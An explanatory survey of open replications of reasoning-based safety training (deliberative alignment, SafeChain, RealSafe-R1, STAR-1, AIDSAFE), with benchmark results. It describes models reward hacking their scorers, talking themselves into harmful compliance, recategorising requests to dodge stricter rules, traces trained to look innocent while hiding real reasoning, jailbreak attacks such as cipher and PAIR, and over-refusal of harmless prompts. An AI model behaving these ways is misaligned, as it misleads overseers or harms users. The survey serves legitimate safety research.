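# Synthetic Safety Reasoning Data and Open Replications of Reasoning-Based Safety Training

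## Reasoning models, safety training and the method open projects copy

Reasoning-based safety training teaches a language model to reason in writing about whether a request is harmful or breaks a rule before it answers. The best-known version is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 and used on o1 and its other reasoning models. OpenAI described the method but did not release the training data. Starting in early 2025, researchers elsewhere built their own data and trained openly available models on it.

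A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace sits between two special markers, and DeepSeek's models show it to users while OpenAI's do not. An ordinary chat model replies without writing a trace first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that any refusal by a chat model therefore has to happen at the first words of the reply, which opens with either an apology or something like "Sure".

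Yamaguchi and colleagues found evidence that a model's reasoning trace affects whether it complies with a harmful request. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five traces for each prompt and five answers for each trace, then compared how much the answers varied with and without the trace held fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the variation in all four models. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the first sentence of the trace was sometimes enough to determine the outcome. The model complied almost every time when the trace began with the question of how someone might commit identity theft (an average score of 0.98 out of 1 over 15 runs), but the score was 0.00 when the trace began with the statement that someone was asking how to commit identity theft. This is an extreme case, because the researchers had picked prompts on which the trace mattered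 most, but it shows why developers might want to train the trace as well as the answer.

A safety reasoning trace is one that considers whether the request is harmful or against a rule. Suppose a user asks for a text message that will trick an elderly man into giving up his banking password. An invented trace, shorter than most real ones, might run:

> The user wants a message that gets an elderly man to hand over his banking password. That is fraud, and a ready-to-send text would give the user most of what they need to commit it. The rule on fraud bars writing deceptive messages to obtain money or passwords, so I won't write it. I should keep the refusal short, and I can offer to describe the warning signs of these scams.

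The harder skill is telling such a request from a borderline prompt, which looks harmful on the surface and isn't. If the user asks how to kill a Python process that won't stop, the trace should get there quickly:

> "Kill" here means ending a hung program. Nobody gets hurt and no rule applies, so I should just answer. They need the process ID and the command to end it, with the forced version as a fallback.

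OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes a reasoning trace from o1. The user had used a simple letter cipher to ask how a pornographic site could take payments that the police couldn't trace. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the wish to avoid detection, checks the request against OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour and notes that the cipher looks like an attempt to get around that policy. It then refuses in one line.

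### Three ways to train a model further

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt together with a finished response and adjusts its weights to make that response more likely, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and a response y, training lowers the sum

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

In a reasoning model, the output y contains the reasoning trace as well as the answer, so whoever supplies the training examples also supplies a way of reasoning. Training on examples from another model is called distillation. The model that writes the examples is the teacher, and the model that learns to reproduce them is the student.

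Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. The usual algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. This gives the student an example of what to avoid, which plain SFT does not.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses and training pushes it towards those that score well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used an algorithm called GRPO, which many open projects have since taken up. It samples a group of responses to one question (16 in their case), gives each a reward r, and computes for each response i an advantage:

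Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Responses that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. For mathematics, the reward can be a simple rule, 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Safety has no answer key, so the reward usually comes from another model, which is less reliable. Guo and colleagues found that long training against a model-based preference reward led to reward hacking, in which scores rise because the model exploits flaws in the scorer. They used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage.

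### The safety gap in the R1-distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six smaller models. It made the smaller ones by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated while building R1. Anyone could download these R1-distilled models, and the small ones fit on hardware that a university group can afford. The distilled models reasoned well for their size, but they also answered many requests they should have refused.

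*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reasoning models respond safely. It tested twelve models on the 310 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark and on 250 jailbreak prompts from another benchmark, WildJailbreak. Jailbreak prompts hide a harmful request behind a disguise or pretext. A guard model, which is a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe, scored the responses. The table gives the share of safe responses for the DeepSeek family and for QwQ, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team.

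| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| R1-distilled, 8B | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-distilled, 14B | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| R1-distilled, 32B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| R1-distilled, 70B | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full) | 84.7% | 62.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 97.1% | 64.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate how often the models helped, because Jiang and colleagues counted the trace as part of the response, and a trace can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. They also scored traces and answers separately on StrongREJECT, pooling the DeepSeek models. Even without a jailbreak, 36.5% of responses had an unsafe answer, and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer.

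Training history explains much of the gap between the full R1 and its smaller relatives. R1 had a reinforcement learning stage that used a safety reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The distilled models received only SFT. According to Guo and colleagues, about three quarters of their 800,000 examples were mathematics and code, and the rest were science, logic and general tasks such as writing and role-play, with no separate category for safety. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found no documentation of safety-specific training for these models.

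Reasoning training may also reduce a model's existing safety. Five of the six distilled models started from base models, which had little refusal training to lose. The 70B model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had trained as a chat assistant. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare 350 pairs of responses from the original Llama and the distilled version. GPT-4o rated the original safer in 45.7% of pairs and the distilled version safer in 32.3%.

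Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied the same effect in a more controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two Qwen chat models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, so the models still encoded the difference, but it led to refusal less often. The pattern did not appear in two runs at 14B or in models of similar size from Google and Mistral, so it should not be assumed in every model.

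Jiang and colleagues also forced the R1-distilled models to skip reasoning by supplying an empty trace. The 7B model's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 99.7%, and even the 1.5B model reached 95.2%. Some of that rise is an artefact, since the guard has nothing to flag in an empty trace, but this effect is too small to explain all of it. The result suggests that the models could refuse, but that their habit of reasoning about every request as a problem to solve led them away from refusing. Switching off the reasoning defeats the purpose of a reasoning model, so the obvious alternative was to train it on examples of reasoning that leads to the right response.

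### Deliberative alignment, step by step

OpenAI had already published an outline of how to produce such examples without asking people to write them. It goes as follows.

1. Start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Write the policies down as specifications in plain language, and sort the training prompts by safety category, so that each prompt can be matched with the specification that governs it.
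3. Put the relevant specification in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message, and have the model respond. With the rules in front of it, the model writes traces that cite and apply them.
4. Have a judge model score the results. The judge also has the specification, so it can check a response against the actual rule and not against a general sense of what is harmful. Discard the poor ones.
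5. Delete the specification from the system prompt of every example that remains. What is left is the user's prompt, the trace and the answer.
6. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
7. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same policy-aware judge as the reward model.

Step 5, which removes the specification from the prompt, is central to the method. Let s be the specification, x the prompt, z the trace and y the answer. During generation, the model samples z and y from p(z, y | s, x) and can copy the wording of a rule directly from s. Fine-tuning then increases log p(z, y | x). The trace still quotes the rule, but the input no longer contains it, so the model can predict those words well only if its weights encode the rule and the kinds of request that call for it. If the specification had stayed in the prompt, the model could have relied on copying, and it would have needed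 the specification in every prompt after training.

By the same argument, a model cannot learn a clause of the specification this way if no trace cites it, so the range of prompts matters as much as the quality of the specification.

OpenAI contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare or rate responses, and with constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, where a model rates them using written principles. Both use the written rules to produce labels and then train on them, so the model has to infer the rules from many examples. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the new method as constitutional AI plus chain of thought, which is a fair summary but leaves out the deletion of the specification.

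In the last step, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the judge replaces the human raters used in the older method and scores responses against the specification. Choosing what the judge should score requires care, because rewarding good-looking traces could teach a model to write innocent reasoning whatever its answer, and the traces would no longer help anyone checking on the model.

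OpenAI reported that o1 became both harder to jailbreak and less prone to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It later trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment and released the weights publicly, but the weights do not contain the prompts, filtered traces or judge used in training. Open projects therefore have to find a substitute for nearly every step, and most begin by leaving some out. In February 2025, Jiang and colleagues sampled responses from the 70B distilled model, filtered them with a guard model and fine-tuned smaller models on the resulting training set, without a written specification or reinforcement learning.

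### The benchmarks

A recipe of this kind can fail by letting harmful requests through, by refusing harmless ones, or by damaging the reasoning that made the model worth using. Papers therefore report several benchmarks together. The main results table in *SafeKey* (2025), a training method for R1-distilled models, sets StrongREJECT, WildChat and WildJailbreak beside XSTest and MATH-500. Scores shift with the judge and the sampling settings, so a figure from one paper rarely transfers cleanly to another. The benchmarks that recur most often are these:

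- **StrongREJECT**: 310 plainly worded requests that violate common policies, with a scoring method that also rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is.
- **WildJailbreak**: a large set of prompts written by language models using tactics found in real conversations, with harmless look-alikes included.
- **WildChat**: real conversations between users and ChatGPT, from which safety researchers take the harmful requests.
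- **XSTest**: safe prompts of ten types that sound dangerous, plus a set of unsafe ones for contrast; the standard test of over-refusal.
- **AIME**: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems for each year.
- **MATH-500**: 500 competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty.
- **GPQA**: graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology; many papers use a harder subset called Diamond.
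- **LiveCodeBench**: programming-contest problems sorted by date, so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data.

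## Generating traces from a stronger reasoning model

In the first half of 2025, three groups built the safety training sets SafeChain (February), RealSafe-R1 (April) and STAR-1 (April) in much the same way. Each group took prompts from existing safety datasets, had a strong open reasoning model write a trace and an answer for each one, discarded the bad responses and fine-tuned smaller R1-distilled models on the rest. The datasets differ most in what the teacher model was given. For SafeChain, it was given only the user's prompt. For RealSafe-R1, it was also given an instruction to look for risks and refuse, and for STAR-1, it was also given a written policy on the relevant kind of harm. RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 produced much safer students than SafeChain did, and the added instructions seem to explain much of the gap.

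### SafeChain: the teacher's ordinary reasoning

Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 12,500 from each of its four types: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, harmful requests in a jailbreak disguise, and harmless ones in a similar disguise. The 70B R1-distilled model responded to every prompt five times, with no safety instruction. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, labelled the responses. The researchers kept a prompt only if all five responses were labelled safe, then picked one of the five at random. This gave them 40,000 examples, 22,112 of them for harmless prompts.

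The five-out-of-five rule removes a prompt if the teacher fails on even one attempt, so the student is never trained on a good response to the requests that the teacher finds hardest to refuse. About 31% of the plain harmful prompts are missing from the final set, compared with 12% of the harmless ones.

The remaining traces read like R1's normal thinking. Jiang and colleagues include an example from a 7B student model trained on these traces, written in reply to a request for napalm recipes. It starts with whether the person is just curious or has bad intentions, then covers the law, the injuries and the ethics, and the option of steering the person towards safe chemistry experiments. The model then refuses.

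Training raised the 7B student's rate of safe responses from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak. The 8B student improved by similar amounts, to 62.3% and 62.8%. The teacher scored 55.3% and 67.2%, so the students ended up roughly as safe as the teacher, but all three models still responded unsafely to about a third or more of the prompts on each benchmark.

SafeChain did better at preserving ability. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained the same students on the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, which have no reasoning trace. The 7B student gave safe responses to 95.2% of StrongREJECT prompts, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. With SafeChain, it scored 39.6%. The obvious next step was to keep the long traces and make them safer.

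### Latent safety awareness

DeepSeek-R1 often helped with harmful requests, so it wasn't clear that it could write good safety traces. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that R1's traces often contained a warning even when it complied. In their example, a user asks how to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1 starts planning, then writes that avoiding the police might involve risky or illegal steps and that it should consider the ethics. It then writes that the user wants practical advice, and gives it. The researchers concluded that R1 noticed the danger but had no specification of what to do about it. They called this latent safety awareness.

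If they are right, the teacher model can already recognize harm, and instructing it to act on that recognition should be enough to make it refuse.

Later work supports the idea, though mostly in models much smaller than R1. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models that reason their way into helping with harmful requests. Asked for a plan to steal shoppers' credit card details, for example, a model may assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the user never said so. In more than 85% of such cases, the model had also noted in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models whether StrongREJECT prompts were safe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. Every prompt in that benchmark is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

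*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran a fairer test with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The R1-distilled models told them apart about as well as ordinary chat models of similar size. The researchers then placed a short instruction before each harmful request, asking the model to decide whether the request was harmful or benign before responding. Without any training, this lowered the 7B distilled model's compliance rate from 80.2% to 54.6%, averaged over StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The same model trained on SafeChain's 40,000 examples, without the instruction, complied 71.4% of the time. *R1-ACT* explains this by arguing that SafeChain's filter selects for safe content but doesn't change how the teacher reasons, which is to understand the problem and then go straight to solving it.

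There is also some evidence about how this awareness weakens. Yong and Bach used a 7B model's internal activations to estimate how harmful the model perceived a request to be over the course of its trace. In one trace they followed sentence by sentence, the estimate dropped after excuses such as "maybe the user is just curious", while a similar measure of willingness to comply rose. Artificially raising the perceived harmfulness could restore the refusal.

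This awareness is limited, especially with jailbreaks. In *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) took requests that had already drawn harmful answers from two 8B models, showed each model the request and its own trace, and asked whether it had considered safety adequately. The models identified the risk in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The 100% rests on a single prompt, because only one of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts had succeeded against Qwen3-8B. The 45% comes from the R1-distilled 8B model on WildJailbreak, where far more attacks had succeeded. That model therefore missed the risk in more than half of these disguised requests, even on a second look with a strong hint. Miao and colleagues tested only successful attacks, so how often the models would raise false alarms about harmless exchanges is unknown.

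### RealSafe-R1: look for the risk, then refuse

To build RealSafe-R1, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues collected prompts labeled "unsafe" in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and added jailbreak prompts from JailbreakV-28k. They chose prompts with clearly unacceptable intent, so that refusal was always the right response.

The teacher was the full DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt came with a one-paragraph instruction to try its best to answer, but to watch for illegal or unethical risks while thinking. If the risks were very apparent, the model had to identify them in the trace, conclude that it should refuse, and refuse in plain words such as "sorry" or "cannot assist with". If there was no clear risk, it was to do what the user wanted. The researchers deleted every response without an explicit refusal and kept 15,000, of which 10,000 were responses to direct requests and 5,000 were responses to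 jailbreak prompts.

This is simpler than deliberative alignment, because there is no policy for the model to reason over. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had found that when R1 was given policies for various categories of harm, it sometimes reasoned at length about how to get around the stricter ones, and ended up justifying an unsafe request by placing it in a category with looser rules. For instance, it might treat a request for a scam script as a question about consumer education. A model that is good at finding solutions can also find ways around rules, and the general instruction gave it fewer categories to choose from. However, the student learns little about where the boundary between safe and unsafe requests lies, because every example is clearly unsafe.

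After one pass through the data, the 32B student's harm score on StrongREJECT fell from 0.25 to 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request in response to the model's replies, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. Under an attack that uses persuasion and misrepresentation, it fell from 0.61 to 0.10. All five students, from 1.5B to 32B, scored 0.00 when no attack was used. On WildChat, the 32B student still complied fully with 31.8% of harmful prompts, down from 49.8%. It also refused more harmless prompts than before.

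The researchers describe the loss in reasoning ability as minimal, and the 32B model's average over five general benchmarks rises from 69.65 to 70.32. The rise comes from an almost eight-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The average over the other four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and coding, falls by about one point, which is still a small loss.

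Zhang, Zeng and colleagues compared RealSafe-R1 directly with SafeChain by testing 8B students trained on each. On plain StrongREJECT requests, the model scored 0.36 without this training, 0.19 after training on SafeChain and 0.00 after training on RealSafe-R1. Under the PAIR attack, the scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.25, so SafeChain gave almost no protection against it.

### STAR-1: reasoning with the policy in view

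*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide an open version of the data step in deliberative alignment. It keeps the policies and publishes them in full, along with the instruction to the teacher.

The researchers began with 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources. People wrote some of the prompts, language models wrote others, and some came from templates. Two datasets, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, supplied more than four fifths of the total. Many prompts were repetitive, so the researchers removed duplicates in three passes, comparing runs of consecutive words, then overall vocabulary, then meaning as measured by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar sentences close together). They used the same methods to remove prompts that resembled the test questions, which left 40,961 prompts.

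Next they defined eight categories of harm: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. For each they wrote a short policy with an objective and three rules, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The privacy policy, for example, requires the model to refuse requests to expose someone's personal information, to mask any that appears in the conversation, and to keep to public, non-identifying facts. Under the self-harm policy, the model should refuse with compassion and refer the user to a helpline.

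GPT-4o then sorted each prompt into one or more categories, and DeepSeek-R1 received the prompt with only the matching policies. This may reduce the problem that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had, since GPT-4o chose the category before R1 started to reason. The problem could still occur within a category. For example, the policy on crime allows historical and educational accounts, and a reasoning model could try to fit a request into that exception.

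The instruction told R1 to check its proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness, cite only the relevant parts of the policy, and decide whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer. It also told R1 to think of the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user". This wording matters because the finished training example leaves out the policy, as in OpenAI's method, so a trace that referred to "the policy you gave me" would make no sense to the student.

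GPT-4o scored the responses, and the researchers kept 1,000 of the best, partly balancing them across categories and sources. Fine-tuning an 8B model on these responses took 45 minutes on eight mid-range graphics cards.

Across five R1-distilled students, the average rate of safe responses on four benchmarks rose by 40 percentage points, while the average score on five reasoning benchmarks fell by 1.1 points. The smallest students gained the most in safety, partly because they started with such low rates.

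| Student | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

The gain depends heavily on the student model. Miao and colleagues used STAR-1 to train Qwen3-8B, a newer model that already refused nearly all of the plain harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. The share of WildJailbreak prompts that got an unsafe answer fell only from 42.8% to 37.4%. STAR-1 seems to be very good at teaching refusal to models that have lost it or never had it, but much weaker at teaching a model to refuse disguised versions of requests it already refuses in plain form.

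Wang and colleagues credit much of their result to policy-based reasoning. To support this, they trained 1.5B and 7B students on 1,000 random SafeChain examples and found them 25.2 points less safe, on average, than students trained on STAR-1. The comparison is suggestive, but the datasets also differ in other ways. STAR-1 used the full R1 as its teacher, while SafeChain used the 70B distilled model. More than half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless, so 1,000 of its examples contain fewer than 500 harmful requests. STAR-1's examples had also passed a much stricter quality filter. Students trained on STAR-1 examples with lower quality scores were still 13.4 points safer than those trained on the SafeChain sample, so the filter can't fully explain the gap, but the teacher and the mix of prompts remain possible explanations.

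### One request in three pipelines

Wang and colleagues print a complete example from STAR-1, in which the user wants to find out where witnesses live or work in order to harass or threaten them. Sending the same request through all three pipelines shows what kind of reasoning a model would learn from each.

In SafeChain's pipeline the 70B model would answer five times with no guidance. If any of the five gave practical help, the prompt would disappear from the dataset. If all five passed the guard, a surviving trace might look like this invented one:

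> Okay, someone wants to track down witnesses and frighten them. Maybe they feel somebody lied about them in court, or maybe they're just angry. Threatening a witness is a crime, though, and people could get hurt. Wait, if they think the testimony was false, there are legal ways to challenge it, and I could explain those. I'll say I can't help with finding anyone and suggest they talk to a lawyer.

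The teacher model refuses, but first looks for a sympathetic reading of a request whose purpose is openly stated. A student model that learns to do this may accept such a reading in a later case.

With RealSafe-R1's instruction in front of it, R1 has a direction to follow as soon as it notices the danger. Again the trace is invented:

> The user wants to locate witnesses to harass or threaten them. I need to check this for risks. Intimidating a witness is illegal and puts people in danger, and the intention is right there in the question. The risk is very clear, so I should refuse explicitly. I'll start with "sorry" and say that I can't assist.

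In a real trace from STAR-1, R1 restates the request, calls it serious, and writes, "I need to check the policies." It selects the harassment policy, cites that policy's first section as requiring refusal, and notes that the user's intent is clear. It considers offering information or redirection but decides against it because the request is directly about harassment. It then plans a firm refusal with a sentence about respecting other people's privacy and safety.

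The student can learn from this example that a rule exists and which section contains it, which neither of the other traces could teach. But the trace never mentions STAR-1's privacy policy, which fits the request best because it gives asking for a person's address as an example of something to refuse. GPT-4o may have filed the request under harassment alone, which would have left the privacy policy out of R1's prompt and limited what the trace could teach.

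*STAR-1*'s other example, a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details, shows the difference between a guided and an unguided trace more clearly. In a diagram in the version Wang, Tu and colleagues published in 2026, a model without safety training considers whether the email is too vague and then polishes it. R1, given the privacy policy, identifies the deception as a privacy violation and refuses.

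### Changing only the instruction

The three datasets differ in their prompts, teachers and filters, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the instruction. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and had DeepSeek-R1 respond under three conditions: no instruction, as a stand-in for SafeChain's approach; the RealSafe-R1 instruction; and their own improved version. The improved version forbids harmful details anywhere in the trace. It also requires R1 to refuse a request that breaks the rules at once, without looking for other ways to fulfil it, even if the user presents it as fiction.

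The same guard model filtered all the responses. Each training set had 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts and 100 responses to harmless ones. The table shows how often harmful requests still got an unsafe response, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of attack.

| Instruction to the teacher | R1-distilled 7B | R1-distilled 8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
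| None | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| RealSafe-R1's | 14.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Improved | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

The test used only 50 harmful questions, so small gaps mean little, but the three conditions rank in the same order for all four students, and adding an instruction has a large effect. For Qwen3-14B, training on traces generated without an instruction had almost no effect. The 7B student's average reasoning score hardly changed under any of the three conditions, but the 8B student's fell about five points with the improved instruction, a larger drop than the researchers' summary suggests.

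Zhang, Loye and colleagues found several faults in the uninstructed traces. In some, the model never recognised the harm. In others, it weighed up whether to fulfil the request, gave away dangerous details while explaining why they were dangerous, or decided to refuse and then complied in its answer. The most damaging fault in their tests was what they call weak vacillation, where the model rejects the harmful core of a jailbreak prompt but hesitates over the framing around it, such as a character it has been told to play. These traces contain nothing unsafe, so the guard does not filter them out. Removing the other faults from a set of 250 training examples made the 7B student no safer, but also removing weak vacillation cut the rate of unsafe responses from 45% to 21%.

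This helps explain why filtering an uninstructed teacher's output works so poorly. The guard can reject harmful responses, but it lets through safe ones whose reasoning wavers, and the student can learn to waver from them. Instructing the teacher changes the reasoning before it is filtered.

The choice of teacher mattered less than the instruction. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher instead of R1, the 7B student gave unsafe responses 30.0% of the time after training on uninstructed traces and 14.7% of the time after training on traces generated with the improved instruction. The instruction still halved the rate of unsafe responses, although the reduction was larger with R1.

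None of the conditions had R1 reason over full written policies, so the results support RealSafe-R1's approach but don't show whether STAR-1's policies add anything to it. In principle, the policies should help most when the right response depends on the details of the request. But Wang and colleagues deliberately limited STAR-1 to requests that almost everyone would consider harmful, which give the teacher few occasions to cite the policies' clauses on academic discussion of hate speech, historical accounts of crime and clarifying questions for ambiguous requests.

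The table below compares the three datasets. In the safety rows, SafeChain and STAR-1 report the share of safe responses (higher is better), while RealSafe-R1 reports a harm score (lower is better).

| | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50,000 from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless | Harmful only, from PKU-SafeRLHF and JailbreakV-28k | 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources, cut to 40,961 |
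| Teacher | R1-distilled 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Instruction | None | Look for risks and refuse clearly | Apply and cite the policy for the category |
| Output kept | One response per prompt, if all five were safe | Explicit refusals | Top-scoring traces and answers |
| Final size | 40,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety result | 7B: StrongREJECT 36.4% to 53.4%, WildJailbreak 49.6% to 61.2% | 32B: StrongREJECT 0.25 to 0.00, under PAIR 0.73 to 0.27 | Five students: up 40 points on average over four benchmarks |
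| Reasoning result | 7B: MATH-500 83.4% to 83.6%, LiveCodeBench 39.3% to 39.6% | 32B: MATH-500 95.9% to 95.7%, LiveCodeBench 53.0% to 52.4% | Five students: down 1.1 points on average over five benchmarks |

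## Generating traces with agents, from written guidelines, or from the model itself

SafeChain, RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 all use traces from DeepSeek-R1 or its 70B variant, so the models trained on them learn to imitate one teacher. Other groups have looked for sources that don't require a strong reasoning model. Some have several copies of a chat model write a trace together, some generate data from a written specification, and some have the student model write its own training data. The main worry about self-generated data is that the model will leave in errors it can't detect.

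### AIDSAFE: agents that correct a draft

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, describe AIDSAFE, a method developed at Amazon. It gets safety reasoning traces out of Mixtral 8x22B, an open chat model. Mixtral plays every role, with different instructions each time:

1. One agent lists the intentions that might lie behind the request, stated and unstated, good and malicious.
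2. Another writes brief reasoning steps and a draft answer, with that list and five policies in front of it. The policies cover hate and violence, fraud, physical harm, illegal activity, and helpfulness and respect.
3. Two agents take turns correcting or adding to the reasoning and revising the answer. They stop when one agrees with the other, or after three rounds.
4. A refiner reads the whole discussion and removes thoughts that are repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent with the policies. It puts the rest in order, in the first person, and writes the final answer.

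Each policy is only a sentence or two long. In the paper, the helpfulness policy has the same text as the hate policy, so unless this is a copying mistake, none of the five policies included an instruction for the agents to be helpful.

Kumarage and colleagues ran the process on 5,000 prompts from BeaverTails, at about 35 seconds per prompt on four A100 graphics cards. Claude 3 Sonnet then scored the traces from 1 to 5. Faithfulness to the policies averaged 4.27, compared with 3.85 when Mixtral wrote the trace in one go. Relevance, coherence and completeness were already above 4.6 and hardly changed.

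The scores at each stage suggest that the discussion produced only part of the gain. The first draft scored 4.07, so about half of the gain came before any agent had corrected another, probably from listing the intentions. Discussion raised the score to 4.31, and the refiner lowered it slightly to 4.27 while cutting the average trace from about 900 tokens to 600. On a second set of harmful prompts, discussion raised the score from 4.22 to 4.47, but the refiner lowered it to 4.24, losing nearly all of the improvement.

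Some errors also remain after refinement. In one published trace, a user wants to insult their boss's race in front of colleagues. The trace correctly cites the policy on hate, but then links the risk of being fired to the policies on physical harm and fraud.

Kumarage and colleagues trained two 7B chat models, Mistral (which the paper calls Mixtral) and Qwen2.5, on the safety traces mixed with 5,000 traces for everyday prompts. For comparison, they trained the same models on the datasets' original answers, which have no traces. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better. The jailbreak row combines StrongREJECT requests with 12 known jailbreak templates, and the last row covers five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

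| | Mistral before | Original answers | AIDSAFE | Qwen before | Original answers | AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on BeaverTails | 76.0 | 79.6 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
| Safe on WildChat | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 59.4 | 96.5 |
| Safe under jailbreaks | 51.1 | 67.0 | 94.0 | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 98.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| MMLU | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

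Mistral started with little safety training and became much safer. Qwen was already safe on ordinary harmful requests, so it improved mostly against jailbreaks. It also lost 15 points on MMLU, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the loss in utility as minimal. Qwen lost even more when trained on the original answers, so the cause may be the fine-tuning set-up or the everyday examples rather than the safety traces.

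Student models trained on traces that Mixtral generated in a single pass were about as safe as those trained on AIDSAFE's traces, but they refused harmless requests noticeably more often. The main benefit of the extra agents therefore seems to be less over-refusal.

### Starting from a specification

The agents in *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) work against each other, unlike AIDSAFE's, which cooperate. The method starts from OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. It labels the rules by type and draws sets of 8 to 13, ordered by priority to resolve conflicts between them. A planner devises an attack, an attacker writes the prompts, a defender replies, and a judge checks each reply against the rules. Once the defender breaks a rule, the model being trained is given the rules and writes a compliant reply to the same prompt.

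SpecAlign turns a long specification into preference pairs, at a cost of about four cents each. The pairs contain no safety reasoning traces, so they don't teach a model to reason over the specification. The method also needs a defender that breaks the rules fairly often. GPT-5.2 broke them too rarely to be useful, and the researchers chose a model from the GLM family instead.

The researchers built ten rule sets with 277 to 720 pairs each and trained three models separately on each set. Average rule compliance, scored by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Better compliance with a sampled set of rules did not always make a model much safer in general. On a separate test of harmful prompts, Llama gave unsafe responses 59% of the time before training and between 42% and 59% afterwards, depending on the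 rule set.

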